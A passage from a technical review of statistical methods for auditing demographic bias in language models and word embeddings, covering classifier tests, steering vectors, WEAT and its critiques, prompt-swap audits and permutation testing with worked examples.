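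The Brunner-Munzel test is unreliable in small samples. For the eight warmth scores, T is 4.95 with 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.003, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, found that the test also rejects too often at strict levels such as 0.005, which auditors often need when they correct for several comparisons. A permutation version, which recomputes T after each shuffle of the labels, is exact under independence. Schüürhuis and colleagues report that earlier simulations found its error rate well controlled even at 0.005.

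### When a classifier finds nothing

Mougan and colleagues prove that under independence every classifier has an AUC of 0.5. But an AUC of 0.5 for one classifier does not prove independence, because another classifier can still predict the attribute perfectly. In the example with warmth scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, logistic regression on the score cannot distinguish women from men because their average scores are the same, but a classifier that uses the score's distance from 0.5 identifies every speaker's sex.

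A classifier can also fail because it was trained on too few texts, or because the auditor discarded the informative features before training. Its accuracy therefore estimates only a lower bound on the total variation distance. Trying several kinds of classifier makes a null result more informative, but no finite number of them can establish independence.

### An audit of library answers

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, used classifiers to check whether language models answer library users differently depending on their sex or race. They tested three small open models from 2024: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B. Each model played a librarian and answered emails in two settings. In the academic setting, users asked about a special collection, the name of a sports team or a city's population. In the public setting, they wanted help with printing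 and signing a form, uploading a résumé or recovering an email password.

The only cue to sex or race was the name at the end of the email. Wang and colleagues drew first names from US birth records and surnames from census data, and balanced the sample across twelve combinations of sex and six racial or ethnic groups. They collected 2,500 responses per model in each setting, from five runs of 500 emails each.

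They represented each response by the weights of the 50 most frequent content words, after removing titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." They then trained logistic regression, a neural network and XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees) on four runs and tested them on the fifth, rotating until every run had been the test set. A t-test compared the five accuracies with chance, which was 50% for sex and 16.7% for race. Three models and three classifiers gave nine comparisons for each attribute and setting, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/9 ≈ 0.0056.

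None of the 18 tests for race was significant. Sex was predictable only from Llama's academic answers, where logistic regression beat chance by 3.64 percentage points and XGBoost by 5.76. The neural network's margin of 1.92 points was not significant. To find the source, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression to all 2,500 responses, and "dear" was the only word with both a large coefficient and a p-value below 0.001. Llama began 66.1% of its answers to women and 48.4% of its answers to men with "Dear" and the user's name.

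The greeting alone predicts sex better than any of the three classifiers did. Predicting "woman" whenever a response contains this word, and "man" otherwise, would be correct for 66.1% of women and 51.6% of men, a balanced accuracy of 58.9%, or 8.9 points above chance. The classifiers were trained on the same word along with 49 others that were mostly noise, so their accuracies understate how much the answers depend on sex.

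### Five scores are few

One weakness of the t-test on five accuracies is its low power. To be significant at the 0.0056 threshold, the average margin has to be about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the scores. Chance alone gives accuracies on 500 responses a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for race and 2.2 for sex, so the margin would typically need to reach about 4 points for race and 5.4 for sex.

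If the predictions were independent, the standard error over all 2,500 responses would be 0.75 points for race and 1 point for sex. XGBoost predicted race from Ministral's public-library answers with a margin of 3.09 points, about four of these standard errors above chance, although the result was non-significant. The other two classifiers had margins of 1.65 and 1.37 points on the same answers. The remaining 17 race margins have a root mean square of 0.75 points, about what independent predictions would produce. The finding of no race signal is therefore less certain for Ministral than for the other two models.

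The second weakness is that the five scores are not independent. Any two of the training sets share three of their four runs, and each test run also helps train the other four classifiers. The t-test assumes independent scores, so its true error rate is unknown.

A label permutation test would address both problems. The auditor shuffles the labels among the names within each run, repeats the whole cross-validation and records the average accuracy. Every shuffle uses the same overlapping training sets, so the comparison accounts for their dependence. It also uses all 2,500 predictions instead of the spread of five averages. A p-value as low as the 0.0056 threshold requires at least 179 shuffles. Using the largest margin among the three classifiers as the statistic would reduce the nine comparisons to three and raise the threshold to 0.0167.

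Permutation would not help detect signals that are missing from the data. The fifty word weights leave out rarer words, word order and the accuracy of the advice. Wang and colleagues call their method a first screen for this reason, and note that earlier studies of human librarians measured completeness and courtesy instead. The race labels were also noisy, because first names were not meant to signal race and each surname received a label at random according to its census shares. A user with the surname Wang could be labelled White. The assigned race would therefore be hard to predict from the answers even if the model reacted strongly to surnames.

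Embeddings of the full responses would capture more than the 50 most frequent words do, but the auditor would first have to remove the users' names. Wang and colleagues left repeated names in the text. This probably mattered little because they used only those 50 words, but an embedding of "Dear Sarah" could reveal the user's sex even if the model greeted everyone the same way.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

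A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal embeddings to find out what information they contain. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, which may never affect the text it writes.

A probe can also succeed by memorising names. Suppose an auditor collects 20 responses for each of 100 names and splits the responses at random, so that every name appears in both the training and test sets. A neural network probe could learn to recognise each name and recall its label. To check for this with a control task, the auditor assigns each name a label by coin toss and trains the same probe to predict it. If the probe reaches 85% accuracy for sex and 80% for the coin-toss labels, most of its success comes from recognising names. Putting all the responses for a name in the same set prevents the problem.

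Mougan and colleagues come closer to testing whether a model uses information about group membership. They use Shapley values to divide each of the model's predictions among its inputs, then train a classifier to predict a person's group from these contributions alone. For a model that predicts income from US census data, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.80 across pairs of racial groups, compared with 0.50 for random groups. Inputs that the model doesn't use don't affect the classifier, but legitimate inputs, such as education, do if the model uses them and they differ between groups.

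### Erasing a linear signal

Another approach is to remove the information and see whether the model's output changes. Let d be the difference between the average embeddings of women's and men's texts. Linear erasure in its simplest form removes each embedding's component along d:

x′ = x − [(x · d)/(d · d)] d.

After perfect linear erasure, both groups have the same average embedding. No coordinate covaries with sex, so the best-fitting linear or logistic regression predicts the same probability for everyone. LEACE provides a formula for this erasure.

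Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the attribute after erasure. In the example with warmth scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the two sexes already have equal averages, so erasure changes nothing and a classifier can still determine everyone's sex from the distance between their score and 0.5. An auditor should therefore test an erased embedding with a nonlinear classifier or a characteristic kernel before treating it as independent of sex.

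In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested whether nonlinear classifiers outperform linear ones on ordinary embeddings. They trained a linear classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer to recognise identity groups, such as the gender of the person in a biography or the group targeted by hate speech. The tests covered eight datasets and eleven families of models, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. Overall, the linear classifier did better by only 0.08 standard deviations.

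The exceptions were a set of tweets labelled for African American English and Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for the groups they mention. On both, the neural network did better by about half a standard deviation. Schröder and colleagues then trained the neural network on one dataset and tested it on others, to check whether it had only learned each dataset's quirks. It kept its advantage when trained on Jigsaw, which is 10 to 20 times as large as the two other hate-speech datasets. For most other training sets, the results were mixed or the two classifiers performed similarly.

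A linear classifier is therefore a sensible first choice for most audits with small datasets. But the study does not show that linear erasure would be enough. An embedding can contain the same information in both linear and nonlinear form. The two classifiers would then perform equally well before linear erasure and very differently after it.

If erasure changes a model's output, the later layers were using information along the erased direction. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the attribute, or it may use nonlinearly encoded information about it that the erasure did not remove.

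### Steering a model towards a group

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering vectors. Each is a direction in a model's internal embeddings that corresponds to a concept, here femininity versus masculinity or Black versus white identity. The method erases this direction and then adds a controlled amount of it back.

To find the gender vector, they ran each model on sentences written by ChatGPT to reflect gender stereotypes. They subtracted the average embedding of neutral sentences from each sentence's embedding, then weighted the result by how much more probable feminine continuations were than masculine ones under the model. For race, they used texts in African American Language and their equivalents in White Mainstream English. They chose the layer and the length of the vector using a validation set.

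During the audit, they removed explicit mentions of the attribute from the prompt, or set them to neutral, and replaced the embedding h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv.

Here v is the steering vector, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is the distance of h from the neutral average along v̂. Subtracting ρv̂ moves every input to the same neutral point along v̂. Cyberey and colleagues then varied λ from −1 (masculine or white) to 1 (feminine or Black) in steps of 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the outputs. The slope of this line is the sensitivity score. A model passes the audit if its score is below the auditor's chosen tolerance.

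They applied this to four simulated decisions:

| Task | Material | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | 500 pairs of utterances, the only evidence about the defendant | Conviction rate; death penalty rate |
| Credit | 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset | Probability of "bad" credit |
| University admission | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and first names | Probability of acceptance |
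| Medicine | Medical exam questions about patients | Probability of the correct answer |

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, along with specialised models for law, finance and medicine. The black-box comparison changed the prompt instead, for example by stating the applicant's sex or using an utterance in the other dialect.

For admissions and medicine, both methods found little bias, mostly below one percentage point. Their results differed most for convictions. The next table is in percentage points, and a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants. The last two columns use steering vectors from different datasets. The dataset for the final column contains texts by authors writing as themselves or as members of another racial group.

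| Model | Dialect changed in prompt | Race stated in prompt | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (law) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Stating that a defendant was Black made every model less likely to convict, but steering towards the Black end of the vector made every model more likely to convict. Death penalty rates changed less, and the largest steering score was 3.81, for Saul-7B.

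For credit, a negative number means that the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women:

| Model | Sex stated in prompt | Names given to only one sex | Steering, gendered-language vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 or −1.30 |
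| Fin-Llama3 (finance) | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

(The paper gives two of the Qwen2.5 figures in opposite order in different places.)

### How far to trust the steering results

The results in the names column are the best evidence that steering detects real bias. Stating the sex in the prompt suggested almost no bias in Llama's credit predictions, but steering gave a score of −5.11. Cyberey and colleagues then replaced the stated sex with first names and found a gap of −4.26, close to the steering result. For the finance model, using names showed bias in the same direction as steering, opposite to the direction suggested by stating the sex.

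That result also shows that a better black-box test could have found the bias without access to the model's internals. Names may also signal more than gender. Llama's gap shrank from −4.26 to −1.26 when the test expanded from names given to only one sex to all names that are at least 90% male or female. The added names are still strong cues to sex, so the names given to only one sex may also differ in what they suggest about age or ethnicity.

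The sizes of the white-box and black-box scores are not directly comparable. A black-box score is the difference between two versions of a prompt, while a white-box steering score is the change per unit of λ, and the size of that unit depends on the vector's length. Saul-7B's conviction score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with a vector from another dataset and layer, scaled differently. The sign of the effect was more stable. The two vectors gave the same sign for every model's conviction rate and credit prediction. They gave different signs for race in Llama's admissions decisions, but both scores were close to zero.

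Steering may also change more than the intended concept. Cyberey and colleagues checked this by measuring how much of the variation in the output each legitimate input explained. In the credit task, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01 for the five most important inputs, compared with up to 0.07 for names. Steering affected legitimate inputs more in admissions, where the share explained by grades fell from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59 for Ministral. The check covers only the inputs listed in the prompt, but a vector derived from dialect could also encode informality, and one derived from stereotyped sentences could encode occupations or personality traits. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help show how much of the effect is specific to race or gender.

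Steering shows that the output depends on a direction inside the model, but ordinary prompts may never move the embedding as far along that direction as steering does. The size of the effect in real prompts therefore matters more to a bank that wants to know how its model treats actual applicants. The steering result is more useful to a regulator who worries that a developer has trained the model to pass tests that explicitly mention sex or race, because it doesn't depend on the wording of the cue.

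## Association tests on word and sentence vectors

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs only the vectors of a few dozen words, which the researcher chooses. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* to look for associations that psychologists had found in people through the Implicit Association Test. That test times how quickly people sort words into paired categories, such as male names with career words. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2017.

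### From cosines to a p-value

WEAT compares two sets of target words, U and V, with two sets of attribute words, C and D. In one of the original ten tests, U contains eight male names, V eight female names, C eight career words and D eight family words. "Attribute words" is a term from psychology, and the protected attribute A in this test is gender, which distinguishes the names in U from those in V.

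The test measures how close two words are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(w, c) = (w · c) / (‖w‖ ‖c‖).

The association score of a target word w is its average similarity to the words in C minus its average similarity to those in D:

s(w) = mean cos(w, c) − mean cos(w, d).

The test statistic adds up the scores in each target set and takes the difference:

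statistic = Σ s(u) − Σ s(v).

The effect size divides the difference between the two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

effect size = [mean s(u) − mean s(v)] / SD of s over U and V.

Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, C contains only "office", at (1, 0), and D only "home", at (0, 1).

| Name | Vector | Similarity to "office" | Similarity to "home" | Score |
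|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Paul | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Amy | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Joan | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The statistic is 0.88 − (−0.88) = 1.76. The average scores are 0.44 and −0.44, and the standard deviation is 0.58, so the effect size is (0.44 − (−0.44))/0.58 = 1.52.

The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles the target words between the two sets. The vectors, the attribute words and each name's score stay the same. (The paper's prose describes permuting the attribute words, but its formula permutes the target words.) Four names can be split into two pairs in six ways, and only the real split reaches 1.76, so p = 1/6. With eight names in each set, there are 12,870 possible splits, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00008.

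The published formula counts only divisions with a strictly larger statistic, which would give p = 0 in this example. According to *Supplementary Materials for: On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), the original code avoided this problem by fitting a normal curve to the statistics from 100,000 random divisions and reading the p-value from its tail. The supplement's code also counts ties, which is required for a valid permutation test.

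Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector. Their test of the association between names and words for careers and family had an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001.

### The sample is a list of words

In an earlier study, 28,108 people took an online test of whether they associated mathematics with men and the arts with women, and the effect size was 0.82. The corresponding WEAT gave 1.06, but Caliskan and colleagues warn that the "subjects" in their experiments are words, in this case 16 words for mathematics and the arts. The two effect sizes are not comparable because the first is relative to variation between people and the second to variation between words.

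The p-value therefore measures how often a random division of these sixteen names would separate their scores at least as well as the labels "male" and "female" do. The researcher picked the names, so the result does not extend to other names. Even a random sample of names would support a conclusion only about names, not about how a model treats a population of users, because the data include no users or text written by them.

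The null hypothesis also differs from X ⫫ A. Independence concerns the whole distribution of the embeddings, whereas WEAT reduces each word to one number. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, rewrite the association score as

s(w) = (w / ‖w‖) · (c̄ − d̄),

where c̄ and d̄ are the averages of the attribute vectors after scaling each to length 1. The test can only detect a difference in average position along the direction c̄ − d̄.

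Embeddings of names almost certainly depend on sex, if only because "she" appears near "Amy" more often than near "John". A test of independence would detect this dependence even if the embeddings held no stereotype. WEAT tests whether men's and women's names differ in how close they are to career words relative to family words. A significant result for names does not show that the embeddings of women's and men's speeches differ.

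### Contrived word lists

The tester's choice of words can influence the result. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that "door" was more male-associated than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female-associated when they were "man" and "woman". They produced similar reversals for "dog" and "cat".

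They describe these results as highly significant, with p-values of 0.0, but the p-values are zero only because the test uses a strict inequality. Two target words allow only two divisions, so a test that counts ties cannot give a p-value below 0.5. The reversals still show that near-synonyms can produce opposite results. With one word in each target set, the effect size is always 2 or −2 (using the standard deviation that divides by n), however small the difference in similarity. For "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly", a test statistic of 0.001 was enough to produce an effect size of that magnitude.

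Longer lists make such reversals harder to produce, but word frequency can still distort the score. In GloVe and a common version of word2vec, frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a neutral word, scaled to length 1, has a dot product of 0.3 with both a male and a female word, whose vectors have lengths 1 and 1.5. Cosine similarity divides by these lengths, giving 0.3 and 0.2, so the neutral word gets a score of 0.1, the difference between them. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most training text, which limits this effect. That doesn't help with lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The alternative measure from Ethayarajh and colleagues projects a word onto the direction between paired words without first scaling the word's vector to length 1.

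*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga et al., 2018) describes an algorithm that selects the words to test, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them. It sorts first names into 12 clusters and 30,000 common words into 64 categories, then picks the three words in each category that are most strongly associated with each cluster of names. To keep the p-values valid despite this selection, the algorithm randomly rotates the name vectors relative to the word vectors 10,000 times and repeats the selection after each rotation. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

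The clusters reflected race, age and sex, and one consisted of Israeli names, a group that an American auditor might not have thought to test. The null hypothesis is that names and words are aligned at random. It is easier to reject if all the vectors vary mainly along the same few directions, because random rotations also destroy that shared structure.

### Averaging before testing

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that WEAT averages similarities before testing them, which discards the variation between individual word pairs. To demonstrate this, they simulated 16 target words and 16 attribute words with no bias, drawing all 256 similarities from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08. They picked out one sample with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value, although a plot of its similarities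 showed no clear pattern. They report that about 38% of samples from the null model had an effect size at least as extreme.

This figure does not fit the model they describe. With 16 independent normal scores, an effect size of 1.27 corresponds to a t statistic of about 3.25 with 14 degrees of freedom, and a value that large should occur in fewer than 1% of samples. They also chose the sample because it was unusual, so its low p-value is not evidence that the test is faulty. If all the similarities are independent draws from one distribution, the 16 scores are exchangeable and the permutation test is valid.

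The objection is stronger for the attribute words. Every name's score uses the same eight career words and eight family words, and the shuffle leaves them fixed. The p-value therefore does not measure how much the result would change with a different list of career words.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead fit a hierarchical Bayesian model to the individual cosine distances (one minus the similarity). Each target word has its own average distance to four kinds of words: stereotypes of its group, stereotypes of other groups, neutral descriptions of people, and unrelated neutral words. These averages vary around overall averages, which the model estimates at the same time. Across three embeddings, the intervals were wide and most differences between the four kinds of words were small. For "priest", the closest words were neutral descriptions of people. The model has no term for individual attribute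 words, so it too leaves out part of the uncertainty. But the neutral control words are a clear improvement, because without them an auditor can't tell whether "muslim" is close to a stereotype in particular or to words about people in general.

### What the effect size measures

Schröder and colleagues set requirements for bias scores used to compare models, including that a score equals zero only when every target word is equally similar to both attribute sets, and that its largest and smallest possible values don't depend on the attribute words. They prove that the association score of a single word meets only the first of these two requirements, and that the effect size meets only the second.

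The largest possible association score is the length of c̄ − d̄, which differs between models, so a score of 0.1 may be close to the maximum in one model and small in another. The effect size always lies between −2 and 2, but it can be zero even when individual words are biased. If John and Amy both scored 0.68 and Paul and Joan both scored −0.68, the effect size would be zero even though every name leaned strongly towards "office" or "home".

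A weak association can also produce a large effect size. The effect size reaches its maximum when the words within each set all have the same score, even if the scores are only 0.01 for men's names and −0.01 for women's. With the standard deviation that the original code uses, the maximum for 16 words is 1.94, so the 1.81 for careers and family shows that the names separated consistently, but the gap may still have been small. In an experiment with job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Schröder and colleagues found a lower effect size for a selection of titles that separated more clearly by gender stereotype. They conclude that WEAT can confirm a bias but not measure its size.

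### Sentences and contexts

WEAT assumes that each word has one vector, which is not true of BERT and similar models. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts WEAT's words into bland templates, such as "This is Katie" and "Katie is here", and applies the same formulas to the sentence vectors. The paper reports SEAT results for seven encoders.

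The results were inconsistent. Tests of mathematics against the arts and of science against the arts should give similar results because they concern nearly the same stereotype. For BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. For GPT, an early OpenAI model, they were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models. They warn against reading a non-significant result as a lack of bias.

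SEAT also shuffles the sentences separately, although each name appears in up to eight sentences that should be shuffled together. This may be one reason the sentence tests produced more significant results than the word tests, even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller. When the encoder averaged GloVe vectors, the effect size for European American and African American names fell from 1.41 in the word test to 0.52 in the sentence test but remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

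A later variant, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test, treats the context in which a word appears as a random effect. The estimate then reflects variation between contexts, but the researcher still chooses the words.

### Whitening vectors that crowd together

In some models, nearly all vectors point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Suppose every vector in the example with four names had a third coordinate of 100. Every cosine would then be above 0.97, and the effect size would fall from 1.52 to 1.30, even though the names would differ exactly as before. Anisotropy distorts the results because it shrinks some scores more than others. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would change neither the effect size nor the p-value.

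In August 2026, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, proposed to correct this by whitening the embeddings before the test:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix, both estimated from up to 100,000 words or sentences. Subtracting μ removes the shared direction, and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. This transformation moves the vectors less than any other that equalizes their variance.

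The ten original tests were run on seven models: GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two models trained with SimCSE, a method that spreads sentence vectors apart. The average cosine between random vectors ranged from 0.059 for word2vec to 0.997 for GPT-2. After whitening, it was at most 0.04 for every model. Of the 70 test results, 12 were no longer significant at the 5% level after whitening, 10 became significant, and the significance of the other 48 did not change.

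Few people would dispute the expected results of two of the ten tests, that flowers are more pleasant than insects and that musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons. Whitening increased the number of significant results in the expected direction on these tests from 10 of 14 to 13. GPT-2's effect size for instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05. Its cosines also matched human ratings of word similarity much better, with the correlation on one benchmark rising from 0.26 to 0.62. This is good evidence that whitening helps with severely crowded embeddings.

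The case is weaker for the other models. Whitening slightly lowered word2vec's correlation on the same benchmark. In the SimCSE version of RoBERTa, it cut the effect size for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance concerned race. For example, GloVe's effect size on the largest set of names fell from 0.95 to 0.24. These tests have no agreed answer, so it is unclear whether whitening removed an artefact or a real association. Ono and colleagues could not explain the pattern.

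The number of changes also overstates the disagreement, since some results barely crossed the threshold. In the SimCSE version of BERT, one race result went from 0.50 (p = 0.022) to 0.32 (p = 0.10). The models are several years old. Ono and colleagues did not test how the results depend on the text used to estimate Σ, or whether whitened scores better predict bias in applications. They recommend reporting results with and without whitening, which also prevents an auditor from reporting only the more convenient set.

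### Remaining uses

WEAT and its variants are most useful for studying the text an embedding was trained on. In a related analysis of 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's word vector was associated with female words and the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women. This result is more informative than a WEAT p-value because it checks the vectors against outside data. Historians and social scientists have used similar methods to trace stereotypes through a century or more of printed text.

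The original word lists are still a common benchmark. *RPAM* (2026), which proposes a new association metric for language models, includes all ten.

An auditor can use these tests as a quick screen when a supplier provides word vectors but no texts labelled by group. The auditor should fix the word lists in advance, include control words, and report each word's score as well as the effect size. Because bias in embeddings is only loosely related to bias in applications, a significant association is a reason to test the application for that stereotype, but the lack of one does not justify skipping the test.

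## Changing the group cue in the prompt

An auditor who can send prompts to a model can choose which group each text appears to come from. The cue may be a name, a pronoun or a stated identity, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman". Whereas the content of real speeches varies with the speaker's sex, the auditor can give the same text both cues, or assign cues to texts at random, as the library study did with names. The cue is then independent of the content Z, and

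P(X | female cue) − P(X | male cue) = Σ P(z) [P(X | z, female cue) − P(X | z, male cue)],

where the sum runs over the texts z. Each text has the same weight P(z) under both cues, so content cannot explain a difference and the auditor doesn't have to adjust for it.

This holds only while the cues stay balanced across the texts. In a side check to their hiring audit, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of applications in which the Black names happened to be on the weaker ones. The rewording seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants on a 5-point scale, but its effect was only 0.01 points when they compared names on the same applications.

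### One answer per prompt

Bouchard (2024), in *An Actionable Framework for Assessing Bias and Fairness*, calls two prompts a counterfactual input pair if they are identical except that they mention different groups. A model satisfies counterfactual invariance if

E[v(X′, X″)] < ε,

where X′ and X″ are its outputs for the two prompts, v measures how much they differ, and ε is a tolerance. Before choosing ε, the auditor has to know how much two answers to the same prompt differ.

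Srinivasan and Abdel's *GenFair* (2025) altered the personal details in a prompt, took one response to each version and counted a fairness fault whenever the tone changed in a way its rules did not allow. It reported fault rates of 73% for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3. With only one response per version, it did not measure how much the tone varies when the prompt stays the same. It describes the decoding as deterministic but gives a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which models choose words partly at random. If a model writes warmly 60% of the time and neutrally 40% of the time whatever the prompt, the tone of two responses will differ in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of pairs. Some of the changes also alter details that can legitimately affect the response, such as seniority. One example turns a "female beginner engineer" who wants career advice into a "male senior engineer".

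Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but the outputs no longer reflect what users see at ordinary settings. A model that answers "yes" 51% of the time at an ordinary setting will answer "yes" every time at zero, and a cue that lowers the probability to 49% will appear to reverse the decision.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues instead compare many outputs from each prompt. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps:

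1. Draw k outputs from the original prompt and k from the altered one.
2. Embed all 2k outputs and compute cosine similarities. The set P₀ contains the k(k − 1)/2 similarities between pairs of outputs from the original prompt. The set P₁ contains the k² similarities between an output from the original prompt and one from the altered prompt.
3. Measure how much the two sets differ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
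4. Pool the outputs, divide them at random into two sets of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new sets. Many such divisions give a permutation p-value.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M),

where M is the average of the two distributions and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum when they don't overlap. The auditor needs to group the similarities into bins first. Otherwise almost every similarity is a different number, and the divergence is close to its maximum even if the cue has no effect.

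The random division must apply to the outputs, not to the similarities. With k = 20, there are 190 similarities in P₀ and 400 in P₁, but they come from only 40 outputs, and one unusual answer to the original prompt affects 39 similarities. Shuffling the 590 similarities would treat them as separate pieces of evidence, although only the outputs are exchangeable. Permuting the outputs requires no further calls to the model, which usually cost far more than the embeddings.

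The test is valid, but it can miss large differences because it ignores the similarities among outputs from the altered prompt. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time when the applicant is a man, and always "yes" when the applicant is a woman. Let the similarity be 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. If the male version is the original prompt, about half the similarities in both P₀ and P₁ are 1, so the divergence is close to zero. If the female version is the original, all the similarities in P₀ are 1 but only about half of those in P₁ are, so the test easily detects the difference. The squared MMD with the same similarity is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 in either direction. An auditor can avoid the problem by using the MMD or energy distance in step 3.

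### Eight roles and four embedders

To demonstrate the method, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to change them. The next table gives the divergences, with an asterisk for p < 0.05. The first two columns of results use OpenAI's ada-002 embedder. The last column uses the Jasper embedder, apparently on the GPT-3.5 answers, since the ada-002 figures that the paper compares with Jasper's match the GPT-3.5 column.

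| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Jasper embedder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09* |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.36* |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.04* |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.14* |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.48* |

With ada-002, the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly fit the expectation. No medical role had a significant effect, and five of the eight results for other roles were significant. The results for smaller models did not fit. For Gemma-2-9B, only three roles had significant effects, and all three were medical. All these models are old, and the experiment tested roles rather than protected groups, so it illustrates the method but provides no evidence of bias.

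Rauba and colleagues report that p-values and effect sizes are sensitive to the embedder. With Jasper and two other alternative embedders, all eight roles had significant effects, including the four medical ones. The distance measure also mattered. In another comparison, two roles were significant under the Jensen-Shannon divergence and all eight under the energy distance. The same answers can therefore pass or fail an audit depending on the auditor's choice of embedder and distance measure, which is another reason to make these choices in advance.

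### Why enough samples will always reject

The more sensitive results are probably correct. "Act as a doctor" is likely to change a model's wording at least slightly, because every word in a prompt affects the probabilities of the words that follow. The same is true of names. If a model recommends an interview 50% of the time for "Emily" and 51% of the time for "Greg", a test with about 39,000 outputs for each name has 80% power to detect the difference. But changing "Emily" to "Sarah" could change the rate by as much. The null hypothesis of identical outputs is almost never exactly true, and rejecting it does not show that the model responded to sex.

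The remedy is to compare swaps between groups with swaps within a group. Let d(a, b) be the distance between a model's outputs for names a and b, averaged over many prompts. The auditor computes

Δ = average d(a, b) for names from different groups − average d(a, b) for names from the same group.

If Δ is close to zero, changing the group alters the output no more than changing the name within a group does. To get a p-value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the names, keeping all outputs for a name under the same label, and recomputes Δ each time. This tests whether the names are exchangeable across groups, so it needs several names per group. It also needs many prompts, because an effect in one prompt may not recur in another.

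### A within-group swap in emergency triage

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, included such a swap in an audit of emergency triage. They turned real hospital records into short case descriptions, added invented first names and asked models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 5. For 9,346 cases, they compared a female and a male version. They also replaced names with others of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1. The ratio in the last column compares changes that made the female version less urgent with changes that made the male version less urgent. (For the same-gender swap, it is the paper's corresponding measure of asymmetry.)

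| Difference between the two prompts | Ratings that changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 |
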